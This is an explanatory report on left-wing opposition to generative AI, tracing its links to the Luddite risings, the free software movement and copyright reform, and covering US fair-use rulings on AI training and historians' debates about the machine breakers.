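# Left-wing opposition to AI and its roots in Luddism, free software and copyright reform

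## The movements, the terms and the claims in dispute

Left-wing opposition to AI is the resistance of socialists, trade unionists, progressive publications and activists to generative AI, which companies train on large collections of text, images, sound or code to produce new material of the same kinds. It grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Opponents' complaints include lost jobs, data centres and the concentration of wealth, but a very common one is that AI companies took creative work without permission or payment. Some opponents call themselves Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines two centuries ago.

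The complaint that AI companies take creative work appears to conflict with an older strand of left-wing politics. For decades many people on the left campaigned against copyright, software patents and proprietary programs, which users may not freely study, change or share. In April 2026 readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, argued about this in the comments on an article about AI in the Ubuntu operating system. In *Well thought out and sensible position overall*, cypherpunks2 (2026) could not understand why "the very anti-capitalist people who say copyright should be abolished" now accused AI companies of theft. A reader called dilinger replied that these people had opposed copyright because global conglomerates used it to impoverish others, and that they opposed AI for the same reason: "it's not about copyright, it's about power and class." Some days later a reader called anton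 suggested that the two groups might not overlap at all and asked for an example of anyone who held both views, but nobody in the thread named one.

### Four groups of people

The Luddites broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over wages, skill and the quality of cloth. They took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who was said to have smashed his knitting frame but probably never existed. According to NPR's *Get with the times* (2026), workers in Nottingham first appealed to their employers in letters to the local papers, and only later sent threats and broke into factories. The state sent in the army, made machine-breaking a capital crime and hanged several people. Brian Merchant, a journalist and self-described Luddite who wrote a history of the rising, told NPR that the workers hated "the way the machinery was being used" more than the machinery itself. The surviving letters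 and court records are a better test of that reading than an interview with an admirer.

Neo-Luddism is the view, held by modern admirers of the Luddites, that people may refuse a technology because of whom it serves and whom it harms. Loeb's *Specters of Ludd* describes a 1990 manifesto in which Chellis Glendinning declared that neo-Luddites were not against technology, while calling for the dismantling of computer technologies and genetic engineering. Loeb says it led to about half a shelf of books and no lasting movement. AI has revived the name. Stening (2026), in *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had declared a "Hot Luddite Summer", that a group of young New Yorkers calls itself the Luddite Club, and that the technology investor David Friedberg still uses the word as an insult. Conniff's *The Return of the Luddites*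 (2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Progressive*, treated students' rejection of AI in classrooms and local fights over data centres as thoughtful resistance.

Free software developers have a different complaint, about control. The programmer Richard Stallman began their campaign in 1983 and started work on GNU, a free operating system, the next year. "Free" here refers to liberty. Stallman explains in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* that the Uber app costs nothing but isn't free in this sense, because its developer keeps power over its users. His argument is about what users may do with their own computers, and it hardly addresses pay for programmers or artists.

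Copyright reformers want copyright to be shorter, narrower or more permissive. They include the free culture movement, which promotes sharing and remixing, and the open access movement, which wants research papers to be free to read. *Property and Theft* (2013), from the American socialist magazine Jacobin, is typical of the reformers' better years. Its examples of injustice include a $220,000 judgment against one woman for downloading twenty-four songs. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Map is Eating the Territory*, recalls a loose alliance of "technology focused lefties" and Google against Disney. In *Labor not property*, an essay for the left-wing publisher Verso, Parker and Goldenfein (2025) write of the file-sharing years, "Once upon a time, intellectual property was the problem." Reform also had supporters with no particular party. In her keynote at a Colorado conference,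 transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson described the photocopying fights of the 1970s as a war between publishers and an alliance of educators and librarians.

Left-wing opponents of AI are the newest group and the hardest to define. Coffin (2026), who dislikes them, reports in *Anti-AI’s Cultural Moment Is Over* that total rejection of AI has had particular legitimacy among "progressives/lefties", who cast it as labour against capital. Many people on the left reject that position. Voxeurop's *The left and AI* describes the European left as torn between rejecting the technology and accepting it.

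Some writers see a single tradition in several of these groups. Gavin Mueller, whose 2021 book *Breaking Things at Work* Loeb reviews, calls hackers "often Luddites to the core" and counts free software among the causes they champion. In an earlier paper, he treated digital piracy as a struggle over work and compared it with machine-breaking and resistance to enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property. This is one theorist's interpretation, and it doesn't establish whether the hackers of the 1980s saw themselves as part of that tradition.

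| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 | Textile workers around Nottingham begin to break machines in the name of Ned Ludd | NPR |
| 1983–84 | Stallman starts the free software campaign and the GNU operating system | Stallman |
| 1984 | The US Supreme Court, by one vote, allows people to tape television at home and watch it later | Silicon Flatirons |
| 1990 | Glendinning publishes a neo-Luddite manifesto | Loeb |
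| 1998 | The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts tampering with digital locks and limits online services' liability for their users' copying | Silicon Flatirons |
| Early 2000s | Record companies and music fans fight over file sharing | Parker and Goldenfein |
| June 2024 | The three major record labels sue Suno and Udio, which generate music with AI | Parker and Goldenfein |
| June 2025 | Two US judges largely side with AI companies against book authors | Silicon Flatirons |
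| June 2026 | Anonymous activists in New York hold a "Summer of Ludd" | NPR |

### Copyright, patents and free software

Copyright gives the creator of a work the exclusive right, for a limited time, to copy, adapt and distribute it. In the United States, copyright and patent law are both based on Article I of the Constitution, which gives their public purpose as the progress of "science and useful arts". Dorrell points out in *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* that this purpose creates a tension, because creators need some reward but a law that is too strict hinders later creators.

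Copyright covers a particular expression but not the idea behind it. In Parker and Goldenfein's example, a novelist who writes about a castaway owns the text, but anyone else may write about a man stranded on an island. In music, a songwriter can own a melody but not a key, a rhythm or a genre. Much of what an AI model learns from a million songs is material that nobody owns, so Parker and Goldenfein argue that a right to payment for training would extend property into style and genre for the first time.

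A patent's owner can stop other people from making or using an invention, including someone who arrived at it independently. Programmers who write all their own code have a good defence against a charge of copying, but they can still infringe a patent on the method the code carries out. The term "intellectual property" covers both copyright and patents, along with trademarks and trade secrets. Someone who marched against software patents in 2005 could defend an illustrator's copyright in 2026 without having changed their mind.

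Free software is software that its users may run for any purpose, study, change, and share with or without changes. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the version that programmers write and can read, so a free program has to come with it. Free software "relies on copyright", as cypherpunks2 conceded in the LWN thread. Many of the movement's licences use copyleft, a condition that lets anyone copy and alter a program so long as they pass on the same freedoms when they distribute it. A developer can enforce that condition only as a copyright holder.

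### How companies train a model, and when US law allows it

To train a model, a developer first copies works into a dataset by downloading web pages, buying and scanning books or, in some cases, taking files from pirate sites. Software then turns the works into numbers. The developer has a text model predict the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real fragment and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights carry statistical patterns of the language, and the model can write new text without access to the dataset. Developers of music generators also start by copying recordings. Suno has acknowledged that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, except those behind paywalls and passwords.

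People disagree about whether a model retains any of the works it was trained on. Udio says that its model stores information about musical styles but no recordings, and Parker and Goldenfein, who are critical of the company, accept that description. It doesn't fit every model. The *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI, has evidence that ChatGPT can reproduce some of its articles almost word for word under certain conditions. Dorrell quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann, who thinks this gives the newspaper a stronger case than many other plaintiffs have.

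US law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. A judge weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end
- the nature of the original, with more protection for creative works than for factual ones
- how much of the work the copier took
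- the effect on the market for the original

No single factor decides whether a use is fair. Fair use is an American rule, while the European Union's 2019 copyright directive sets out specific exceptions for text and data mining.

Two decisions from June 2025 show how much the fair use factors leave to judges' interpretation. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that Anthropic's downloading of some seven million pirated books was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the plaintiffs had brought too little evidence that machine-written books would flood the market for theirs. He expected that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. A judge had earlier ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used Westlaw's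 summaries of court decisions to build a rival legal search tool. By November 2025, Samuelson counted 59 US lawsuits over generative AI. These rulings did not resolve whether training is legal, so a campaigner who calls it "theft" is making a moral charge.

Samuelson also argued that videotape, photocopiers and file sharing gave people whole copies to watch, read or hear, whereas an AI developer copies works to analyse them. On that view, a teenager who pirated albums did something closer to the core of what copyright forbids than an AI company does. The usual reply is that the teenager copied on a much smaller scale and wasn't selling a product that competes with the musicians.

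### The politics do not line up neatly

"The left" here means people, parties, unions and publications that seek more economic equality and less power for owners of capital. US surveys often report on Democrats or liberals, a different and broader group.

Free software has never belonged to the left in this sense. In *From Internet Farming to Weapons of the Geek*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman writes that hackers' ideologies range from anarchist to socialist and from liberal to libertarian. Eric Raymond, who promoted the rival idea of "open source" in the late 1990s, was a libertarian. In 2013, *Jacobin* described the opposition to intellectual property as "a sort of Left-Right coalition". Some of the bluntest slogans against intellectual property now come from rich executives. Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright* (2025) reported a post by Twitter co-founder Jack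 Dorsey that read in full "delete all IP law".

People outside the left also accuse AI companies of theft. In January 2026 nearly 1,000 artists signed a *New York Times* advertisement that described generative AI as "theft — plain and simple", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (2026). IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) identifies the campaign's organiser as the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 members from the creative industries. The major record labels accused Suno and Udio of "wholesale theft" in 2024, and their trade association wants licences negotiated on "free market principles". Counting every accusation of theft as left-wing would make the left appear to have reversed its position on copyright even if it had not.

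### Three claims

The historical claim is that the left used to oppose the ownership of ideas and now defends it. An essay on the digital-policy site Bot Populi makes this claim sympathetically, calling intellectual property a "lifeboat" that progressives have seized after decades of fighting it. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, argues that it was the anti-copyright activists who "flipped", by siding with some of the world's biggest companies.

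Dated manifestos, licences, magazine articles and court filings are the best evidence on this. They can show what a named person or organisation held in a given year, though not how many others agreed. Some of these texts complicate the history. *Jacobin*'s 2013 article condemned the copyright regime but warned that outright abolition would leave creators without support and leave "digital capitalists" free to exploit common culture. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group long involved in copyright disputes, has hardly changed its position. In January 2026 it argued that licensing mandates would favour the largest technology firms, since only they could afford the deals. In August, *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) compared alarm about AI to Hollywood's alarm about the videotape recorder.

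The explanatory claim concerns the reason for whatever change did occur. The LWN readers had already proposed three explanations: inconsistency, a steady concern with corporate power, or different people speaking at different times. An activist's blog post, *A Critique of “fluffy” Leftist and Progressive #AI Paths*, chooses the first and calls the use of copyright against AI companies "counterproductive and hypocritical". The essay *Intellectual Property Won't Stop AI* fits none of them perfectly. Its author denies that knowledge is a commodity at all but would be "happy to use copyright law to bury AI, if that works". Statements by the same person before and after 2022 are the most useful evidence, but they are much scarcer than statements by different people. Surveys can identify who opposes AI, but they can't show whether those people have reversed themselves unless they also include questions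 about copyright for the same respondents.

The strategic claim is that opponents of AI can learn from earlier campaigns. The evidence includes studies of boycotts and the results of strikes, lawsuits and licences, but in each case it is hard to separate what a campaign achieved from what would have happened anyway. Even a clear legislative victory may have little effect. In 1992 the American recording industry won a levy on digital audio tape machines and blank tapes, to be paid to copyright owners. The computer industry successfully lobbied to keep hard drives out of the law, and music copying moved to computers.

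## What the records show about the Luddites

Most of the surviving evidence about the Luddites comes from people who were trying to catch them. Magistrates, town clerks and army officers wrote to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for public order, and enclosed witness statements, spies' reports and threatening letters sent to employers. Local newspapers also reported individual attacks. Randall (2006) uses this material in *Engines of Mischief* to reconstruct three separate disputes that shared a name, a trade depression and two bad harvests.

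### Stocking frames, shearing frames and power looms

The first dispute began in the villages around Nottingham among framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked knitting machines called frames. Most rented their frames and worked for hosiers, merchants who gave out the work and paid by the piece. The knitters objected to falling piece rates, untrained workers and "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn up the back. They did not object to the frame itself, which was about two centuries old. Cut-ups were made on a wide type of frame, which knitters had long used for other goods without complaint.

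The violence escalated in stages. Early in 1811, men at the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the machines without ruining them. Griffin writes in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that they left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behaviour. In March a crowd went back to Arnold and smashed the frames themselves. That November, men attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell, and the defenders shot one of them dead. The attackers then forced their way in, broke every wide frame and wrecked the furniture, but spared the standard frames.

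The knitters made specific demands in their letters. In one, to a hosier named George Rowbottom, they demanded "full price full fashion and proper price and size", beside a drawing of a gallows. In another declaration, issued from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", they cited a charter from Charles II, which they believed allowed them to enforce the law by destroying frames that made fraudulent goods.

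The Luddites didn't always choose their targets carefully. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* includes a letter of February 1812 to the Home Office from Robert Baker, a magistrate in Nottingham. He wrote that resentment of underpaying hosiers was "the leading feature" of the attacks, but that some had no motive anyone could trace. The collection also includes a poster offering a £200 reward for the men who broke five frames at Lenton, "all of which were working at the FULL PRICE". The workshop's employees signed a statement that they had no complaint against their master. They may have felt obliged to sign, but the poster still suggests that the Luddites didn't only punish bad employers.

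In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the Luddites objected to the machine itself. Croppers there finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears. Their trade was skilled and well organised, and the shearing frame threatened to abolish it. A letter to a Mr Smith told him to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" or expect 300 men to destroy them and burn his buildings. At one workshop in Honley, the attackers smashed a shearing frame that its owner had already dismantled out of fear, but left his hand shears alone. At Linthwaite, though, a servant testified that thirty or more men with blackened faces had broken ten pairs of shears.

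Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms. Their protests were more mixed than those of other Luddites, with food riots and radical politics in the same weeks, and drew much larger crowds. About 3,000 people marched on one mill near Stockport in daylight. On 24 April 1812 rioters burned down a factory at Westhoughton that housed some 170 steam looms.

### Frames, soldiers and executions

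Nobody has a reliable count of the machines destroyed. Randall gives fifty frames for the first night at Arnold, Griffin gives sixty, and *Luddite frame breaking*, a page on the history of the knitting industry from Knitting Together, gives sixty-three. The same page gives more than 800 for the whole campaign into 1812. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, thinks the evidence is too thin to say how many frames each attack destroyed, so he counts incidents instead. He finds 151 in the East Midlands during the two main phases, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812. Only 27 were outside Nottinghamshire, and most of those inside the county were in villages.

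The troop numbers vary mostly because historians count different forces. The Home Secretary said the government had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottingham, more than for any previous local disturbance. By May 1812 three generals commanded about 13,000 men across the disturbed regions. In *The machine breakers* (1952), Hobsbawm puts the figure at 12,000 and points out that Wellington had taken a much smaller army to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall cites the historian Robert Reid's estimate of 35,000, which includes the local militia.

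Breaking a frame was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. In February 1812 ministers introduced the Frame Breakers' Act, which raised the maximum penalty to death. It became law by early March. The Act covered the stocking and lace frames of the Midlands, and its title did not mention shearing frames or power looms. Byron asked the House of Lords, "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?" George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, wanted the Luddites crushed but had a more practical objection. He warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man.

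Coldham was right about the informers, and Randall considers the Act useless for prosecution, although he thinks the threat of the gallows, together with more troops, did subdue the Midlands. The next Nottinghamshire assizes sentenced five men to transportation under the old law, because their offences predated the new one. The mass hangings took place in 1813, when the authorities executed seventeen men. By then Yorkshire Luddites had murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, and raided houses for guns, so seventeen is not the number hanged for machine-breaking. Navickas, in *The Pentrich Rising*, describes a late case from 1816, in which sixteen men destroyed over fifty new lace frames at a Loughborough factory that had cut wages by a third. Their leader, James Towle, was hanged that November after refusing to name the others.

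### What the Luddites were defending

Hobsbawm called much of this "collective bargaining by riot". He argued that an ordinary strike was hard to hold together because the knitters were scattered across dozens of villages, had no strike fund and could easily be replaced. Breaking the frames guaranteed a stoppage and hurt the owner directly. His best evidence is a letter that the Nottingham town clerk wrote in 1814 about a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. The clerk explained that the strikers could simply withdraw their labour because most of them owned their machines. Against firms that rented out the machines, he wrote, destroying the machines had been the "most effectual" pressure.

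This account fits the East Midlands much better than Yorkshire. Hobsbawm accepted that some workers fought labour-saving machines as such, but he thought they were less hostile and more selective than legend has it. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80, for instance, spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson gave the risings a moral and political meaning. He placed them at a time when Parliament was scrapping the old laws that protected skilled trades and imposing free markets "against the will and conscience of the working people", a過phrase that Griffin and Randall both quote in substance. A good deal of evidence in the archive supports him. Parliament repealed the old woollen statutes in 1809. In one song, Luddites looked forward to the day when "Custom and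 Law" would establish the old prices. When the knitters petitioned for regulation in April 1812, they collected more than 10,000 signatures within days.

Thompson also thought that Luddism was close to revolution, and other historians have disputed this more than any of his other claims about it. Malcolm Thomis saw it as a calculated industrial tactic with no real link to radical politics. John Dinwiddy re-examined the evidence and found that trade disputes and radical politics did become entangled in the later stages in the north, but saw no sign of this in the East Midlands. The Yorkshire letter to Mr Smith supports his finding about the north. Its writer blamed the timing of the attacks on the Prince Regent's decision to keep the existing government.

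Roberts doubts that even the Nottinghamshire rising was simply a wage negotiation. Almost a quarter of the incidents he studied did not involve frame-breaking, and half of those were arson. He connects these other incidents to the loss of the small extras that village knitters needed to survive, as enclosure, meagre poor relief, rising prices and falling wages made their lives harder.

The blogger Goedecke, in *Anti-AI nostalgia and the cult of the past*, describes the Luddites as conservatives protecting an "all-male elite guild fraternity". He is responding to Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine*, Goedecke says, portrays them as friendly, left-wing and almost feminist. His main evidence is a Luddite letter in Kevin Binfield's edition of their writings. The letter demands that an employer dismiss the women in his workshop and "take men into your employ again".

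Goedecke has a point that admirers of the Luddites tend to omit. The wide frame was a threat partly because women and apprentices could work it after little training, and by late November 1811 Luddites were breaking some frames because women worked them. But while "elite" suits the croppers, whose union was among the strongest outside London, it is wrong for most of the knitters. Roberts estimates that two-thirds of the knitters worked in the coarser branches, where they earned roughly a third of what a well-paid knitter could make in a good week. The Luddites also had supporters outside the threatened crafts. The dead after one attack on a power-loom mill at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. In Nottinghamshire two men shot and wounded a hosier who had reportedly cut two women's wages and sneered that they should "tell Ned Ludd".

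The Luddites defended apprenticeship rules that kept wages up by keeping people, many of them women, out of the trades.

### Wages rose for months, and machines came back at different speeds

Machine breaking won pay rises. On 26 March 1811, two weeks after the first attack at Arnold, a meeting of Nottingham hosiers condemned the violence and in the same resolution recommended a return to the "OLD PRICES". The agreement seems to have held through the summer. In November the hosiers improved their offer, and some silk hosiers added sixpence a pair. The attacks eased for a while after each offer.

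Neither deal lasted, because the hosiers who signed couldn't bind the others. Baker had noticed that hosiers who paid the higher rates "found themselves undersold" in London. The knitters then asked Parliament for a law to regulate the whole trade. The Lords rejected their bill in July 1812, and Randall thinks continuing attacks had helped the hosiers defeat it.

Hobsbawm judges the method more favorably, mainly because he sets a lower standard. He asks whether rioting kept wages steady against employers who always wanted to cut them, and concludes that it was "at least as effective" as anything else available before national unions, though he admits the alternatives were poor. His conclusion is plausible for the eighteenth century, when many riots by miners and seamen ended in victory or compromise.

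The Luddites' effect on machinery depended heavily on who owned it. By early April 1812 most of the small cloth-finishers around Huddersfield had taken down their shearing frames or had them smashed, but the big mills kept theirs. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and stationed soldiers in it, and on 12 April the defenders drove off a large assault and fatally wounded two attackers. So long as mills like his could finish cloth more cheaply, a small master who gave up his frames risked losing his trade. In Lancashire the owners of the Middleton mill announced that they would stop using power looms, reportedly because no insurer would cover them, but the weavers won no general concession.

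Earlier campaigns had delayed machinery for longer. Shearmen in Wiltshire burned mills and barns in 1802. According to a petition of 1816, Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but their number was now "Increasing Every Day". In Somerset, riots in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of general use until the late 1780s.

### The threshing machine riots of 1830

The best test of whether machines caused unrest comes from a later uprising. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks. Hand threshing supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. The riots, accompanied by threatening letters signed "Swing", spread across southern and eastern England and involved more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks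 on officials.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes. They located threshing machines through farm surveys and 549 newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale with a thresher. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of the others.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, and some unrecorded local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. The economists therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other influence on rioting, and chose soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. Before 1830, heavy-soil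 parishes had not been noticeably more or less riotous than others, and they had similar population densities and levels of poor relief.

Other things being equal, a parish with entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. Dividing the second number by the first gives the estimate of about 6.4 extra riots for each extra machine. A simple regression that doesn't use soil gives only about 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine.

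The evidence that threshing machines led to riots is stronger than the estimate of how many riots each one caused. The records missed most of the machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters are known to have attacked threshers, only 36 had a newspaper advertisement that mentioned one. If the gaps were similar elsewhere, each recorded machine represents several actual machines, and the effect of each was well below 6.4 riots. The method also assumes that soil influenced riots only through threshing machines. The checks on earlier unrest make this assumption more believable but can't prove it.

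Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers had fewer other jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. They regard both findings as suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use once they split the sample in half.

Less research covers what happened to the machines afterwards. The abstract of an earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the riot areas, but the 2020 article doesn't include that result. Historians' evidence also suggests a slowdown. Griffin finds that in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s, and that farmers who replaced them risked arson. Hobsbawm thought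 the farm labourers, the weakest of all the machine breakers, had been the most successful.

The rioters of 1830 had some help from their employers. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers were leaving their threshing machines in the open for the crowd to destroy. Many magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, rebuked the magistrates for it. The radical journalist William Cobbett thought the machines barely paid. With labour cheap and the savings doubtful, a farmer gave up little by going back to the flail, whereas a mill owner who gave up power looms might go out of business. This may explain much of the difference between 1830 and 1812.

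The labourers suffered heavily for the delay. Across all the counties involved, the courts sent 505 people to penal colonies and had 19 hanged. The labourers also soon lost their wage gains. On 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were already marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its agreement.

### What archives and regressions leave out

A letter signed "Ludd" is weak evidence of who wrote it. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received one that threatened fire and murder over wages and grain prices. It was written by a fifteen-year-old employee called Thomas Gardner. Spies' reports often contradicted each other, and the people who knew most said nothing, out of loyalty and perhaps fear. A notice transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* threatens death to anyone who gives information about frame-breaking.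 Roberts adds that letters and diaries mostly preserve the views of better-paid knitters who could write.

The records also probably omit some of the Luddites' victories, which makes their success harder to judge. Newspapers and letters to London reported mill fires, but a manufacturer who heard about a fire and decided not to buy a machine probably left no record.

Caprettini and Voth's figures show that machines made riots more frequent, but not that riots protected anyone's income. To measure the effect on income, someone would have to compare wages over many years in places that were alike except for the rioting.

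It is hard to know how far the defeat of 1812 applies to protest in a democracy. Most of the Luddites could not vote, the law banned their unions, and the government sent an army against them. Hobsbawm argues that the manufacturers who introduced the machines prevailed "by means of the state", with public opinion mostly against them. If so, voters with some control over the state might have produced a different outcome. Thompson wrote in his book that causes lost in England "might, in Asia or Africa, yet be won", a line that Randall quotes in a later essay.

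The Luddites lost partly because of repression and partly because of competition. A hosier who paid full price lost sales to one who didn't, and a small finisher without a shearing frame lost work to Rawfolds. This competition didn't depend on soldiers, and it would work in much the same way in a country where everyone can vote. Voters could restrain it with a rule that binds every firm in the trade, which is roughly what the framework knitters asked Parliament for in 1812.

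## Neo-Luddite writing from the 1980s to generative AI

The Luddites left letters, songs and petitions but no general theory of technology. Later writers who have tried to supply one fall roughly into two groups. Labour writers ask who controls a machine, and who loses pay or skill when an employer brings it in. Anti-industrial writers object to large-scale technology itself because of what it does to health, nature and small communities. Almost all the labour writers are on the left, but some anti-industrial writers despise the left.

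### Labour writers and anti-industrial writers

The political theorist Langdon Winner turned Luddism into a method of inquiry. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he argued that people depend on technical systems they no longer understand. He proposed that people take these systems apart or go without them for a while to learn how the systems affect them, a method he called "epistemological Luddism". He suggested, for example, leaving broken systems unrepaired to see what people missed.

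Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) gives an example closer to the Luddites' own disputes. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed moulding machines that unskilled men could operate. The castings were worse and cost more, and the company gave up the machines after three years, by which time it had broken the moulders' union.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied how American industry automated machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers had developed two methods. With record-playback, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part, then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements in advance. Industry chose numerical control, and Noble argued that managers liked it partly because it took decisions away from the shop floor. But the US Air Force also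 paid for much of the development, and it wanted aircraft parts too complicated for a machinist to shape by hand, so it is hard to say how much the managers' wish for control mattered. In essays from 1983, Noble defended the Luddites outright, admiring them for judging machines by their effects on people at the time and not by promises about the future.

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist, came to the subject by interviewing people whom modern technologies had made sick. Winner or Noble could have written one principle of her 1990 manifesto, that all technologies are political, but not its programme, which called for dismantling computers, television, and nuclear, chemical and genetic engineering technologies. A union can bargain with an employer over a machine tool, but it has no obvious counterpart to bargain with over television.

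The neo-Luddite writer Kirkpatrick Sale presented the Luddites as early opponents of industrialism in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995). He promoted his ideas by smashing a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage. He also bet Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, $1,000 that industrial society would collapse by 2020. The judge they had chosen ruled for Kelly.

The most notorious anti-industrial text of the same year, Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto, began with a long attack on "leftism". Kaczynski killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society. Conservative criticism of AI today is peaceful and has more to do with family, faith and work. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy, a progressive technology campaigner, says that the most compelling argument she has heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. *The American Conservative*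 published an article by Day (2026) titled *The Left Is Right About AI*.

Recent academic writers have mostly returned to labour and power. Jathan Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) asks critics to combine a mechanic's understanding of how a system works with a Luddite's understanding of whom it serves. Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022) came out shortly before ChatGPT and is largely about systems that sort and score people, for example in welfare and policing. McQuillan argues that these systems suit institutions that want to exclude people, and that they could serve fascist politics. He wants councils of workers and local people to decide whether to use them at all.

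None of these writers based their arguments on the ownership of creative work. Complaints about ownership became prominent through artists such as the illustrator Molly Crabapple, who began protesting soon after the image generator Midjourney appeared. The two views are compatible, but neither implies the other.

Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retold the Luddites' story for general readers as a labour dispute. Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026) is an interview with him for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In it, he says that the wide stocking frame was no great technical advance and that what mattered was how owners used it.

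Merchant hears similar stories about AI from the hundreds of workers he has contacted. Many illustrators used to pay the rent by making pictures for companies' internal presentations, where an AI image 60 or 70 per cent as good will do. Translators increasingly correct a machine's output, and their employers use this to justify lower pay. Merchant admits that the people who write to him are somewhat self-selected.

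His history is less convincing about the life the Luddites were defending. He portrays them as contented home workers who set their own hours and mainly resisted the factory. The Nottinghamshire knitters did work at home, but most of them were poor, and they were fighting over pay and quality, not factories.

### Mueller's link between Luddites and hackers

The media scholar Gavin Mueller makes the most direct intellectual link between Luddism and the campaigns against copyright. His *Breaking things at work* (2021) treats the Luddites' conflict with their employers as one that workers still face. Current Affairs' *The Luddites Were Right* (2021), a favourable review, begins with delivery drivers at three hospitals who attacked robots with baseball bats in 2013 and shut others in basements. Mueller argues in Novara Media's *Luddites, Hackers, Saboteurs* (2021) that "to be a good Marxist is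 to be a Luddite." He traces a tradition from the Luddites through early internet hackers to people who repair and salvage machines today.

Mueller had worked out the argument about hackers in an academic article, *Piracy as Labour Struggle* (Mueller, 2016). It starts from a disagreement among Marxists about skill. Michael Hardt, Antonio Negri and Paolo Virno thought that computing would make workers more independent, because employers can't fully take over people's creativity and use of language. Mueller prefers the bleaker view of Harry Braverman, who argued in the 1970s that the methods of the management theorist Frederick Taylor separated planning from doing. Managers learned what skilled workers knew and broke the job into simple tasks, which let them set the pace and replace anyone who objected.

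Drawing on the philosopher George Caffentzis, Mueller adds that employers can mechanise mental work too, so long as it is repeatable and follows rules. He therefore expected knowledge workers to defend their skills much as craft workers had, and published this argument six years before ChatGPT was released.

Mueller's main example is the early software trade. Computer hobbyists swapped programs and took them apart to learn how they worked. Companies then began to sell programs as products, restrict access to the code and add copy protection, which turned people who had been half programmers into customers. In 1976 Bill Gates wrote an open letter accusing most hobbyists of stealing their software. When a company released Locksmith, a program that defeated copy protection on the Apple II computer, software magazines blacklisted it. In response, the hobbyist Charles Haight started his own magazine,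 *Hardcore Computing*, which ran advertisements for Locksmith and printed instructions for breaking copy protection. Mueller sees Stallman's copyleft licence as part of the same struggle, because it let programmers keep working on shared code in their own way.

The software pirates who followed divided the work among themselves without a boss. They met on bulletin boards, which users reached by computer over telephone lines. Suppliers obtained a program, crackers disabled its protection and sometimes fixed its bugs, and couriers carried copies to other boards. Many pirates also had jobs in the industry. Prosecutors charged Intel and Microsoft employees who had cooperated with pirate groups, and one prolific music pirate worked at a Universal disc factory.

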